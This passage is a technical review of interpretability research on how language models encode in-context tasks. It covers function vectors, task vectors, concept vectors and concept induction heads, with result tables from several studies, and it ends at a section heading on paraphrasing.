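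The effect also depends on the layer where the vector is added. Todd and colleagues got the highest accuracy when they added it in the early or middle layers, with a sharp drop about two-thirds of the way through the network. If the vector directly raised the logits of the right words, adding it near the end should still work, because the residual stream would carry it to the output unchanged. The drop suggests that later layers have to act on the vector to produce the answer.

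All these tests insert the vector, so they show only that the chosen heads' output is enough to trigger a task. Yin and Steinhardt later used ablation to test whether the model relies on these heads when it has real examples.

### Different formats and ordinary sentences

The vectors came from prompts that marked inputs with "Q:" and outputs with "A:", so they might have worked only in that format. Todd and colleagues tested them in GPT-J on 20 other formats, such as "input: … output: …". The vectors raised average accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled prompts and from 6.2% to 40.0% on prompts with no examples. Accuracy varied more across these formats than it had with the original one.

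They also inserted words into ordinary sentences, let the model write five more tokens and checked whether the correct answer appeared among them. These are the results for GPT-J and the antonym vector, in per cent, where x stands for the inserted word:

| Sentence | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5 | 55.2 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3 | 67.7 |
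| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4 | 52.7 |

GPT-J normally completed the first sentence for "limitless" with "without limits", but with the vector it wrote "finite". It normally completed the last sentence for "injure" with "harm", but with the vector it wrote "heal", which contradicts the text.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the zero-shot ones, because the model had several tokens in which to produce the answer and Todd and colleagues added the vector again at each new token. This may be why the past-tense vector scored 49% to 67% on four of the five sentences they tried, compared with 19.7% in the original format with no examples. When added repeatedly, the French vector sometimes made GPT-J keep writing in French after translating the word correctly, so it carried more than the one-word task in the examples.

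### Do the vectors just encode likely answers?

The function vector for capitals might only make all capital cities more likely, rather than represent the task of finding a country's capital. The model would then have to choose the city that matches the country in the prompt.

Todd and colleagues converted each task's vector directly into token probabilities, using the step that normally converts the model's final residual stream. For many tasks, the most probable tokens were possible answers. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plurals vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". But the antonym vector gave words related to opposition, including "counterpart", "negate" and "destroy", and the French vector gave mostly meaningless fragments.

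To test whether this vocabulary was enough, they then optimised new vectors from scratch to produce the same probabilities as the original, either for its top 100 tokens or for all 50,000 or so. If function vectors worked only by promoting likely answers, the new vectors should have worked too. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with no examples, in per cent.

| Task | Original vector | Copy matching top 100 tokens | Copy matching all tokens |
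|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capitals | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Matching the top 100 tokens clearly wasn't enough, though it partly worked for capitals and plurals. The copies that matched every token did much better on antonyms and French, but this may be only weak evidence for the vocabulary explanation. The original vector has only 4,096 numbers, so a vector that reproduces 50,000 probabilities may have to be close to the original in most respects. For capitals, the full match did worse than the partial one, but those figures varied a lot between runs.

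The words that the vector promotes in practice are better evidence. Given the input "South Africa" and the capitals vector, GPT-J's log probability for "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", rose by 4.7. "London" and "Paris", which are among the top tokens of the vector itself, rose by only 1.3 and 1.0. With the antonym vector and the word "static", the largest increases went to words such as "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic". The effect depends on the input, so it isn't just a general boost to one class of words.

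Todd and colleagues also considered a different kind of shortcut. In some word-embedding systems, adding a fixed offset to the vector for one word gives the vector for a related word. Antonyms can't work like this. If v is the offset that turns "big" into "small", it must also turn "small" back into "big":

big + v = small

small + v = big

If adding a vector v turned each word into its antonym, then big + v = small and small + v = big. Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so v is zero and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. The same reasoning applies to days of the week, where seven steps return to the start. Yet when given "Sunday", GPT-J answered "Monday" with a "next item" vector and "Saturday" with a "previous item" vector. These vectors therefore can't work as a single offset between word embeddings. Later layers could still respond to the vector by applying a different change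 to each word, which is close to what Todd and colleagues mean by triggering a function.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector represents a task, it might be possible to build a vector for a new task out of existing ones. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They had vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first item. Subtracting "copy the first" from "capital of the first" should leave something like "give the capital", and adding "copy the last" should tell the model where to apply it:

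capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

For the list above, the right answer is "Paris". The table compares this composed vector's accuracy with that of a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with the model's ordinary accuracy given ten examples. Unlike the earlier results, these figures include inputs that the model gets wrong when given examples.

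| Task on the last item | GPT-J: ten examples | GPT-J: extracted vector | GPT-J: composed vector | Llama 2 70B: ten examples | Llama 2 70B: extracted vector | Llama 2 70B: composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
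| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Composition worked best for GPT-J on capitals, where the composed vector nearly doubled the accuracy that the model achieved with real examples. But composition failed on French, and in Llama 2 13B the composed vector for capitals scored only 0.37, compared with 0.73 for the extracted one. Results were more consistent in Llama 2 70B, where the two vectors' scores differed by at most 0.08 on all eight tasks. The composed vector scored low there only on tasks where the extracted vector also did, so the problem was in the task vectors rather than the arithmetic used to compose them.

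Todd and colleagues suggest that the vector arithmetic works when it combines two separate skills, selecting a word from the prompt and transforming it. They report only compositions of this kind, so their results provide little evidence about whether two transformations, such as translating a word and making it plural, would combine the same way.

### Separating learning from application

Hendel and colleagues approached the same idea from learning theory. In ordinary machine learning, an algorithm uses training data to find the parameters of a function, then applies that function to new inputs without looking at the data again. They asked whether in-context learning has the same structure. Let S be the examples in the prompt, x the new input and T the transformer. The hypothesis is that

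T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here A is a "learning algorithm" that compresses the examples into a vector θ, and f applies the rule in θ to the input. This is a strong claim, because a transformer could instead compare the new input with every example each time it answers, in which case no single vector would be enough.

They proposed that the division falls at some layer L. Up to that layer, the model builds θ at the last token, which in their prompts is an arrow. After it, the model uses θ and x to work out the answer. An ordinary run can't test this cleanly. The early layers can read x while they build θ, and the later layers can go back to the examples. Hendel and colleagues dealt with these problems by using two separate runs, shown here for antonyms:

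1. The model reads "hot → cold, big → small, plum →". The word "plum" is a dummy query, there only so that the prompt has its usual form. The researcher saves the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
2. The model reads just "up →". At layer L, the researcher replaces the arrow's residual stream with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run. The answer should be "down".

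The vector can't depend on "up", which wasn't in the first prompt, and the later layers can't attend to the examples, because the second prompt has none. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the query out of θ more directly, by blocking attention to it, but this performed poorly.

They chose L for each model by trying different layers on a separate development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, despite their different sizes and depths. The models were LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). The 18 tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, and every answer was a single token.

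On average, the two-run procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that each model had with ordinary examples. With neither examples nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. A few individual results show how much the averages conceal:

| Model and task | No examples | Task vector | Ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B, capitals | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
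| LLaMA 7B, first item of a list | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 12B, next letter | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

The vector did nearly as well as the examples on antonyms and capitals. LLaMA 7B usually gave the first item of a list without being shown the task, so its result on that task is hardly evidence for the vector. In Pythia 12B, the vector beat real examples at finding the next letter, so the two-run procedure doesn't simply reproduce the ordinary computation. Pythia 2.8B lost most of its ability to translate into Spanish when it was given the vector instead of the examples.

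### When the vector contradicts the examples

The two-run test shows that the later layers can perform the task without the examples, but in normal use they can read them. To test whether the model would then use the examples, Hendel and colleagues kept one task's examples in the prompt and inserted the vector for another task. For instance, the examples might map "go" to "went" while the vector came from prompts that map "go" to "going".

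| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly did the task encoded in the vector. Hendel and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the examples. This is fair for the later layers, which could still attend to the examples, though the examples rarely determined the answer. However, the insertion overwrites whatever information the arrow had gathered from the real examples by layer L, so the test compares the vector only with what later layers can still read from the examples. The test is also small, with only three pairs of tasks.

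Hendel and colleagues then checked whether the vectors were consistent by making 50 for each task in LLaMA 7B, changing the examples and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks, and formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional plot. So the vectors mostly reflect the task, not the particular words used to demonstrate it.

Converting the vectors into vocabulary gave mixed results. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for French-to-English translation gave some weight to "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the vector for the same task gave mostly single letters and common words such as "in" and "and". GPT-J's vector for capitals gave cities such as "London" and "Berlin", much as its function vector had.

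### How the two vectors differ

Function vectors and task vectors support the same general claim, but they are different objects.

| | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Outputs of 10 to 100 selected heads | The whole residual stream at one position |
| Prompts needed | An average over about 100 | One, with a dummy query |
| How it enters the model | Added to the existing residual stream | Replaces the existing residual stream |
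| Layer | About a third of the way through | The best layer on a development set |

The task vector is easier to make, and it directly tests whether one position holds enough information to do the task. But it contains whatever the heads and MLPs have written there, including any traces of the dummy query, so it doesn't identify the components responsible. The function vector does identify them, so researchers can study particular heads further, for example by testing whether they are also induction heads and what happens when they are removed.

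The methods' headline numbers can't be used to rank them. Hendel and colleagues report 80–90% of ordinary accuracy, with a layer chosen for each model. Todd and colleagues report 57.5% for GPT-J on different tasks and prompts, counting only inputs that the model can get right.

Todd and colleagues compared function vectors with the averaged residual stream from their first test, which resembles a task vector. Over their six tasks, adding this average raised GPT-J's accuracy with no examples from 5.5% to only 9.5%. With shuffled examples, accuracy reached 79.5%, compared with 90.8% for the function vector. But Todd and colleagues added the average to the residual stream, while Hendel and colleagues replace the residual stream with their task vector. Todd and colleagues also report the comparison at layer 9, although the average had given 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12. The result shows that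 selecting heads improves on a simple average, but it isn't a fair test of task vectors as Hendel and colleagues use them.

### How the examples combine

Neither discovery explained how the model turns several examples into one vector, a gap that Hendel and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

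They extracted a function vector from each individual prompt instead of averaging over many. To find what a single example contributes, they let the last token attend only to that example and the new input, and called the resulting vector vᵢ. They then looked for weights that would reconstruct the vector for the full prompt:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

One set of weights, fitted across a whole batch of prompts, closely reconstructed the real vectors. The average cosine similarity between the reconstructed and real vectors was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and the fit accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. Inserting the reconstructed vectors also recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy.

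Some additivity is expected, because an attention head's output is already a weighted sum over positions. It is less obvious that the same weights should work for different prompts, since a head can attend to different positions in each one. In prompts with clear examples, attention depended mostly on position, with later examples getting more attention.

The pattern changed when Wang and colleagues mixed in ambiguous examples. "Paris → Paris", for instance, could be an example of either capitalising a word or copying it unchanged. Even when two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous, the heads gave each clear example more attention than each ambiguous one. Replacing the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from clear examples removed this preference, so the heads were responding to something in the keys.

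The preference became stronger when the examples could attend to earlier ones, and this usually produced a better function vector. Most of the consistent improvement came from changes in where the heads attended, while changes in the information they moved had more varied effects. A function vector is therefore close to a sum of each example's contribution, but the model can give more weight to the examples that identify the task.

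A model can also get a task from a written instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from both instructions and examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two kinds of vector relied on partly different attention heads, and using them together worked better than using either alone. If each vector fully represented the task, combining them should have helped little.

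## What function vectors and task vectors fail to carry

Work since 2025 has challenged the idea that a function vector or task vector holds just the task itself, so that an antonym vector means only "give the opposite." Some researchers find that the vectors also contain the format and language of the prompts they came from, which makes them less abstract than their names imply. Others argue that a single vector cannot represent certain tasks, however carefully researchers extract it.

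### One relation in several formats

A representation of the antonym relation alone should be the same whether a model is asked for the opposite of "hot" in English, asked for it in French, or asked to choose the letter of the right answer from four options. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested this in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), using two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), they extended the test to two Qwen 2.5 models and seven relations, including antonyms, categories and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English.

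In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors built for each prompt from the heads with the highest FV scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when the prompts used the same type of question. But open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation gave nearly orthogonal vectors. The vectors still clustered by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word instead of its letter. Changing the language mattered less. In the 2025 study, function vectors from open-ended antonym prompts in English and French clustered together.

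Two function vectors can have a large part in common and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose each is the sum of the same antonym part, of length 1, and its own format part, of length 3, with all three parts at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

Patching between prompt formats suggests that real function vectors share some information across formats. Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts in Llama 3.1 70B. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average, but by only 0.02 in the opposite direction. They accept that function vectors carry some abstract information, but describe its level of abstraction as "antonym in MC format" rather than "antonym".

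### Finding concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, which works as follows for each head:

1. The researcher records the head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, about 550,000 in all.
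2. The researcher labels each pair 1 if the two prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't, ignoring the format.
3. The head's score is the rank correlation between the similarities and the labels.

A head scores high if its outputs for antonyms resemble one another across formats and differ from its outputs for plurals. Unlike the FV score, this score does not measure whether the head affects the answer. The sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs is a concept vector.

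The top tens of the two rankings share at most one head in any model, although both kinds of head tend to be in similar layers. The rankings overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top hundreds share 28 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten. Concept vectors still depend somewhat on format. In the 2025 study, antonym and category vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

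### Steering with each kind of vector

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects on ambiguous prompts that mix examples of one relation with examples of English-to-French translation. The model normally translates the final word, and they used the vectors to try to make it apply the other relation instead. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points, when the final word was "salty" and the vector came from antonym prompts. Without a vector, "sweet" had a probability of 2%.

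| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | Fragments of French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The bracket comes from the multiple-choice format, which puts it before the answer's letter. Across relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as function vectors from French prompts did, so function vectors seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language". By contrast, when the ambiguous prompts contained Spanish antonyms, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards a Spanish antonym.

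But concept vectors are poor at starting a task. In the 2025 study, with no examples in the prompt, function vectors gave about 50% accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 58% in the larger one, while concept vectors gave 14% and 2%. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a concept vector can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, but a function vector can introduce one.

The comparison depends on how researchers build the vectors. Antonym vectors of both kinds had almost no effect in 2025 when they came from multiple-choice prompts, but the concept vectors worked in 2026. The 2026 function vectors were also built from only one to five heads and then multiplied by 10 or 15. Todd and colleagues used many more heads and did no scaling.

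It is also unclear whether models use concept vectors in ordinary few-shot tasks. No concept head ranked among the five most influential heads in patching experiments, even when patching between formats. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may detect the relation before FV heads act on it, or may form a backup circuit. Patching one head at a time could miss either arrangement. The 2025 study also found concept vectors that matched the right relation when the model's answer was wrong, so a model can detect a relation without applying it correctly.

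Some relations, such as "previous" and "next", had no concept vector. For these two, no head in the Llama models scored above 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for verbal relations. Llama 3.1 70B still got 98% right on questions about familiar lists, such as which day follows Monday, and 62% when it had to find the item before or after a marker. Opiełka and colleagues suspect that the model handles each kind of sequence separately. Its accuracy at continuing letter patterns fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to 10% after two permutations of the alphabet and to zero after ten. Their method detects only linear representations, though, so the model could still encode "next" in another form.

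### A task vector as a single example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues ask how much a task vector can carry. They conjecture that an inserted task vector works like a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt. The ICLR 2026 version calls this blended example a "representative demonstration".

The argument starts from simplified transformers that have no softmax and learn to do linear regression from examples. Each example is a pair of vectors (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = W xᵢ, and the model must infer the matrix W. Given all n examples, a one-layer model can estimate W, up to a constant factor, as

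W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and apply W′ to the new input x. If the prompt contains only a task vector, the model has one blended pair:

x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

Its estimate is then W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ, and its answer is

W′x = ȳ (x̄ · x)

This matrix has rank one. The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the answer always lies along ȳ, and the input changes only its length and sign.

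Dong and colleagues found some evidence of such blending in a real language model. The last arrow in a prompt drew on all the example answers just before the layer where inserting a task vector works best. Altering a later example changed the vector more than altering an early one, as their theory predicts, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results for function vectors.

### Why two-way mappings should fail

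Consider the task of switching a letter's case, with "a → A" and "A → a" in the same prompt. Let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1). With both examples available, the estimate is

W′ = [0 1; 1 0]

which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and back again. If a task vector blends the examples with equal weights, then x̄ and ȳ are both (½, ½), and

W′ = [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]

Either letter now gives (¼, ¼), which is halfway between "a" and "A", so the model has no basis for choosing.

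Different weights would not help. A two-way task needs y = W′x and x = W′y. If W′ has rank one, x and y both lie along ȳ, so x = ky for some number k. Applying W′ to both sides gives y = kx = k²y, so k must be 1 or −1. The only possible two-way tasks are then copying (x = y) and exact negation (x = −y).

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B with ten examples. Each two-way task combined a familiar task with its reverse.

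| Task | One way: examples | One way: task vector | Two-way: examples | Two-way: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present to past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The letter-case task gives the clearest evidence, because the model performed perfectly with examples. With the vector, it usually produced the right letter but not reliably the right case, much as in the toy calculation. The translation and past-tense results are weaker evidence, because the model also performed poorly with ordinary examples.

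The exceptions were copying, with a task-vector accuracy of 0.98, and antonyms, with 0.73. Copying fits the theory, but antonyms fit only if the model represents opposites as negatives of each other, which the accuracy scores do not show.

Taken literally, the formula also predicts failures that don't occur. If every answer lay along ȳ, a task vector could not capitalise 26 different letters, yet the task vector scored 0.91. The layers after the insertion are nonlinear and can already capitalise, so the vector may only need to select that ability. The proof therefore applies to the simplified model, and the experiment shows that real task vectors have trouble with the same kind of task.

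A possible remedy is to use more vectors. Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow in a prompt with four examples. In Llama-13B this gave 72.5% accuracy on two-way tasks, compared with 70.4% for one vector and 67.2% for the examples alone. The improvement over one vector is smaller than would be expected if lack of capacity were the main problem. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) also suggests that task knowledge is distributed over several vectors. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the answer words in the examples supply local vectors for the model to combine.

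### Finding a negation and finding its scope

Negation is a more natural test. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and its scope, the part it affects, is "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether function vectors and task vectors could make GPT-J and Qwen3-4B find each of these in sentences from online reviews.

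The test included only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten examples. The best vectors found the negation word about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For the scope of the negation, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the vector and the output format.

A scope usually contains several words, which may be hard for a vector to elicit. But in GPT-J the vectors also had little effect when the answer was only the scope's last word, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Yanaka and Yamamoto also suggest that the models may not grasp the idea of scope from examples. Accuracy with ten examples varied widely with the output format. GPT-J got 56.9% when copying out the scope but only 22.6% when putting brackets around it.

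Success with the negation word does not show much understanding either, because a simple baseline scored 64.7% on that task, slightly above both models with ten examples. The contrast between the two tasks is therefore only suggestive, but it fits the view that vectors work best for simple operations the model can already do.

### Alternatives to a single fixed vector

An ordinary function vector adds the same numbers to the residual stream whatever the new input is. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, work out what this leaves out. Let u be a head's output when the prompt contains examples, and let u′ be its output when it ignores the examples and attends only to the other tokens. Splitting the head's attention into these two groups gives an exact identity:

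u = w u′ + b

Here w is the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, and b is the information the head reads from the examples. If 60% of the attention goes to the examples, w is 0.4, and the other tokens contribute 0.4 times as much as they would without the examples. A function vector supplies something similar to b but does not scale down the other tokens' contribution.

A task operator stores both w and b for every layer and for different parts of the prompt. Xiong and colleagues average these values over several inputs, which makes the identity approximate, and apply the averages to prompts without examples. Across four models and eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning, they report better overall accuracy than function vectors, task vectors and two other methods. On simple tasks such as capitalisation, the older methods already recovered much of the benefit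 of examples. In a 32-layer model, b alone takes 32 times as many numbers per position as one vector, so the advantage of task operators may come partly from this extra capacity and not only from the scaling.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task information in one place but proposes that it can span more than one direction. If related tasks differ in only r ways, a model should need only r coordinates to identify the current task, even when its residual stream has thousands. In the paper's linear model, the main error in estimating the task depends on r, not on the size of the residual stream.

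Tang and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with prompts that demonstrate factual relations, patching only part of the residual stream from a clean prompt into a corrupted one. Patching a subspace of 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other dimensions restored none. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and inserting the coordinates for another relation moved the model's answers towards that relation. This is good evidence that the recoverable task information is compact, but the experiment doesn't measure whether the subspace improves on an ordinary task vector. Tang and colleagues caution that patching a subspace can steer a model through mechanisms it doesn't normally use, and don't claim to have found the full circuit.

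A different approach is to judge a vector by how closely it reproduces the model's probabilities. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs:

d = average of Σ P_examples(c) · ln [P_examples(c) / P_vector(c)], summed over the possible labels c

Suppose a model gives "positive" an 80% probability for a review with examples in the prompt and 60% with the vector. Accuracy is the same in both cases because the answer doesn't change, but the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.09. In tests of four extraction methods on four classification tasks, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude.

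Kwon and colleagues then fitted a matrix that takes the model's final state on a prompt without examples and predicts how examples would change it, so the resulting vector varies with the input. Across eight classification tasks and five models, this raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods. But the method adds the vector after the last layer, where the vector can only adjust the final scores. It can imitate the result of in-context learning without triggering the computation that normally produces it, so its success is weak evidence of how the model stores a task.

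Researchers can also train a vector instead of extracting one. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) train one vector for the tokens at the end of the prompt, which produce the answer, and another for the remaining tokens. On the 18 text tasks from Hendel and colleagues' study, they report higher accuracy than with 15-example prompts. The comparison isn't like for like, because the vectors are trained on up to 256 labelled questions per task. Still, the result shows that a small addition to the input can be very effective. Ding and colleagues think the vectors mainly bring out answers the model already has.

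### What a vector needs to contain

These results do not contradict the basic idea of task encoding. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that models perform better in context when their internal representations separate tasks more clearly. The pattern held in Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and during the training of OLMo-7B. Fine-tuning the earlier layers improved task encoding and performance more than fine-tuning the later ones, as one would expect if early layers identify the task and later layers carry it out.

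A vector can make a model give antonyms without fully representing the task. It only has to distinguish that task from others the model can do, and it can also encode the prompt's format and still work in similar prompts. The evidence supports treating function vectors and task vectors as triggers of this kind, but not as complete or format-free representations of a task.

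## The case that some heads copy meanings instead of tokens

A function vector can trigger translation, but it doesn't contain the word to translate. If that word is further back in the prompt, another component has to bring it forward. Token induction heads are badly suited to this because they copy one token at a time, and a word and its translation may not split into matching tokens. The English bird name "waxwing" might be two tokens, "wax" and "wing", while the Russian "свиристель" might be five. No token in the English word corresponds to the first token of the Russian one, and translating "wing" alone would give the wrong word.

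Feucht and colleagues propose that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. These differ from the semantic induction heads described by Ren and colleagues, which promote a related word. The proposal is called the dual-route model, after a theory that people reading aloud recognise familiar words whole and sound out unfamiliar ones piece by piece. People with deep dyslexia, who have trouble with the second route, may read "canary" as "parrot". Feucht and colleagues looked for the two routes in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

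### Scoring the two kinds of head

The second token of a word provides the test. A head that copies only the next token should make "wax" more likely, while a head that carries the whole word should also make "wing" more likely once "wax" is in place. The test uses activation patching, shown here with invented probabilities:

1. The model reads "I saw the waxwing! I saw the". The researcher saves each head's output at the final "the".
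2. The model reads another prompt that ends in "I saw the" but never mentions a waxwing. The researcher replaces one head's output at the final "the" with the saved one. The probability of "wax" rises from 0.001 to 0.003, so the head does some kind of copying.
3. The researcher adds "wax" to the end of the second prompt and keeps the patch at "the". The probability of "wing" rises from 0.020 to 0.021, so the head's output also held information about the rest of the word.

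The rise of 0.001 in the last step is the head's concept copying score for this prompt. The rise in "wax" can't separate the two kinds of head, because both should cause it. The token copying score therefore uses random tokens, which have no joint meaning to copy. If r₁ is the first token of a random string, and c₁ and c₂ are the first two tokens of a word, then

token copying score = average of P(r₁ with the patch) − P(r₁ without it)

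concept copying score = average of P(c₂ after c₁, with the patch) − P(c₂ after c₁, without it)

The patched head cannot directly raise the probability of "wing", because it writes to the position before "wax" and later layers have to retrieve the information from there. This may be one reason the scores are so small. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b scored 0.0011, about ten times the runner-up's score. Most of the ranking therefore depends on differences of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the scores need support from other experiments.

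A head could also pass this test by copying several tokens at once without representing their meaning. To check, Feucht and colleagues measured how much more likely each head made the second token of a random string. These effects were weaker, which suggests that concept heads do more than copy lists of tokens.

The two copying scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Few heads are therefore important for both kinds of copying, although every model had some that ranked in the top 64 on both scores.

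### Where the heads attend

When a token induction head is about to copy "waxwing", it should attend to the next token, "wax". A concept induction head should instead attend to "wing", because models tend to gather the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. Token copying scores tended to rise with attention to the next token, and concept copying scores with attention to the word's last token. Both correlations were significant and similarly strong, but the data were noisy, so a head's attention pattern is only a rough guide to what it copies.

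Feucht and colleagues used public snapshots of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b from different stages of training to track the copying scores and attention patterns of the top four heads of each kind. They found that concept heads learn to attend to the ends of words as training goes on.

### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues tested what each kind of head contributes by using prompts made of two numbered lists. The first might contain ten French words, ending in "9. froid, 10. mort". The second gives the English translations up to "9. cold, 10." and leaves the model to fill in the last one. Other versions ask for synonyms, antonyms or an exact copy. The model has to find the tenth item in the first list, then transform or copy it as the task requires.

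They mean-ablated increasing numbers of heads, using averages from 1,024 documents of general text. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails quickly | Mostly intact |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Much less affected | Fail quickly |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

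Each ablation damages a task that the other leaves mostly intact, so the results can't be due only to general damage to the model. English copying still works after either ablation, as the dual-route model predicts, because either route can reproduce a familiar word.

The separation was weaker for single-token words than for words of two or three tokens. Removing concept heads did less harm to the translation of single-token French words, so token heads may help with those. This fits the theory, since a word and a token are hardest to tell apart when the word is one token long.

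The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in the other models. In Llama-3-8b, capitalising words seemed to depend on both. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt nonsense copying. Pythia-6.9b is the hardest case for the theory, because removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Pythia differs from the other models in other ways too, so this comparison can't test the idea.

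### Paraphrasing instead of copying

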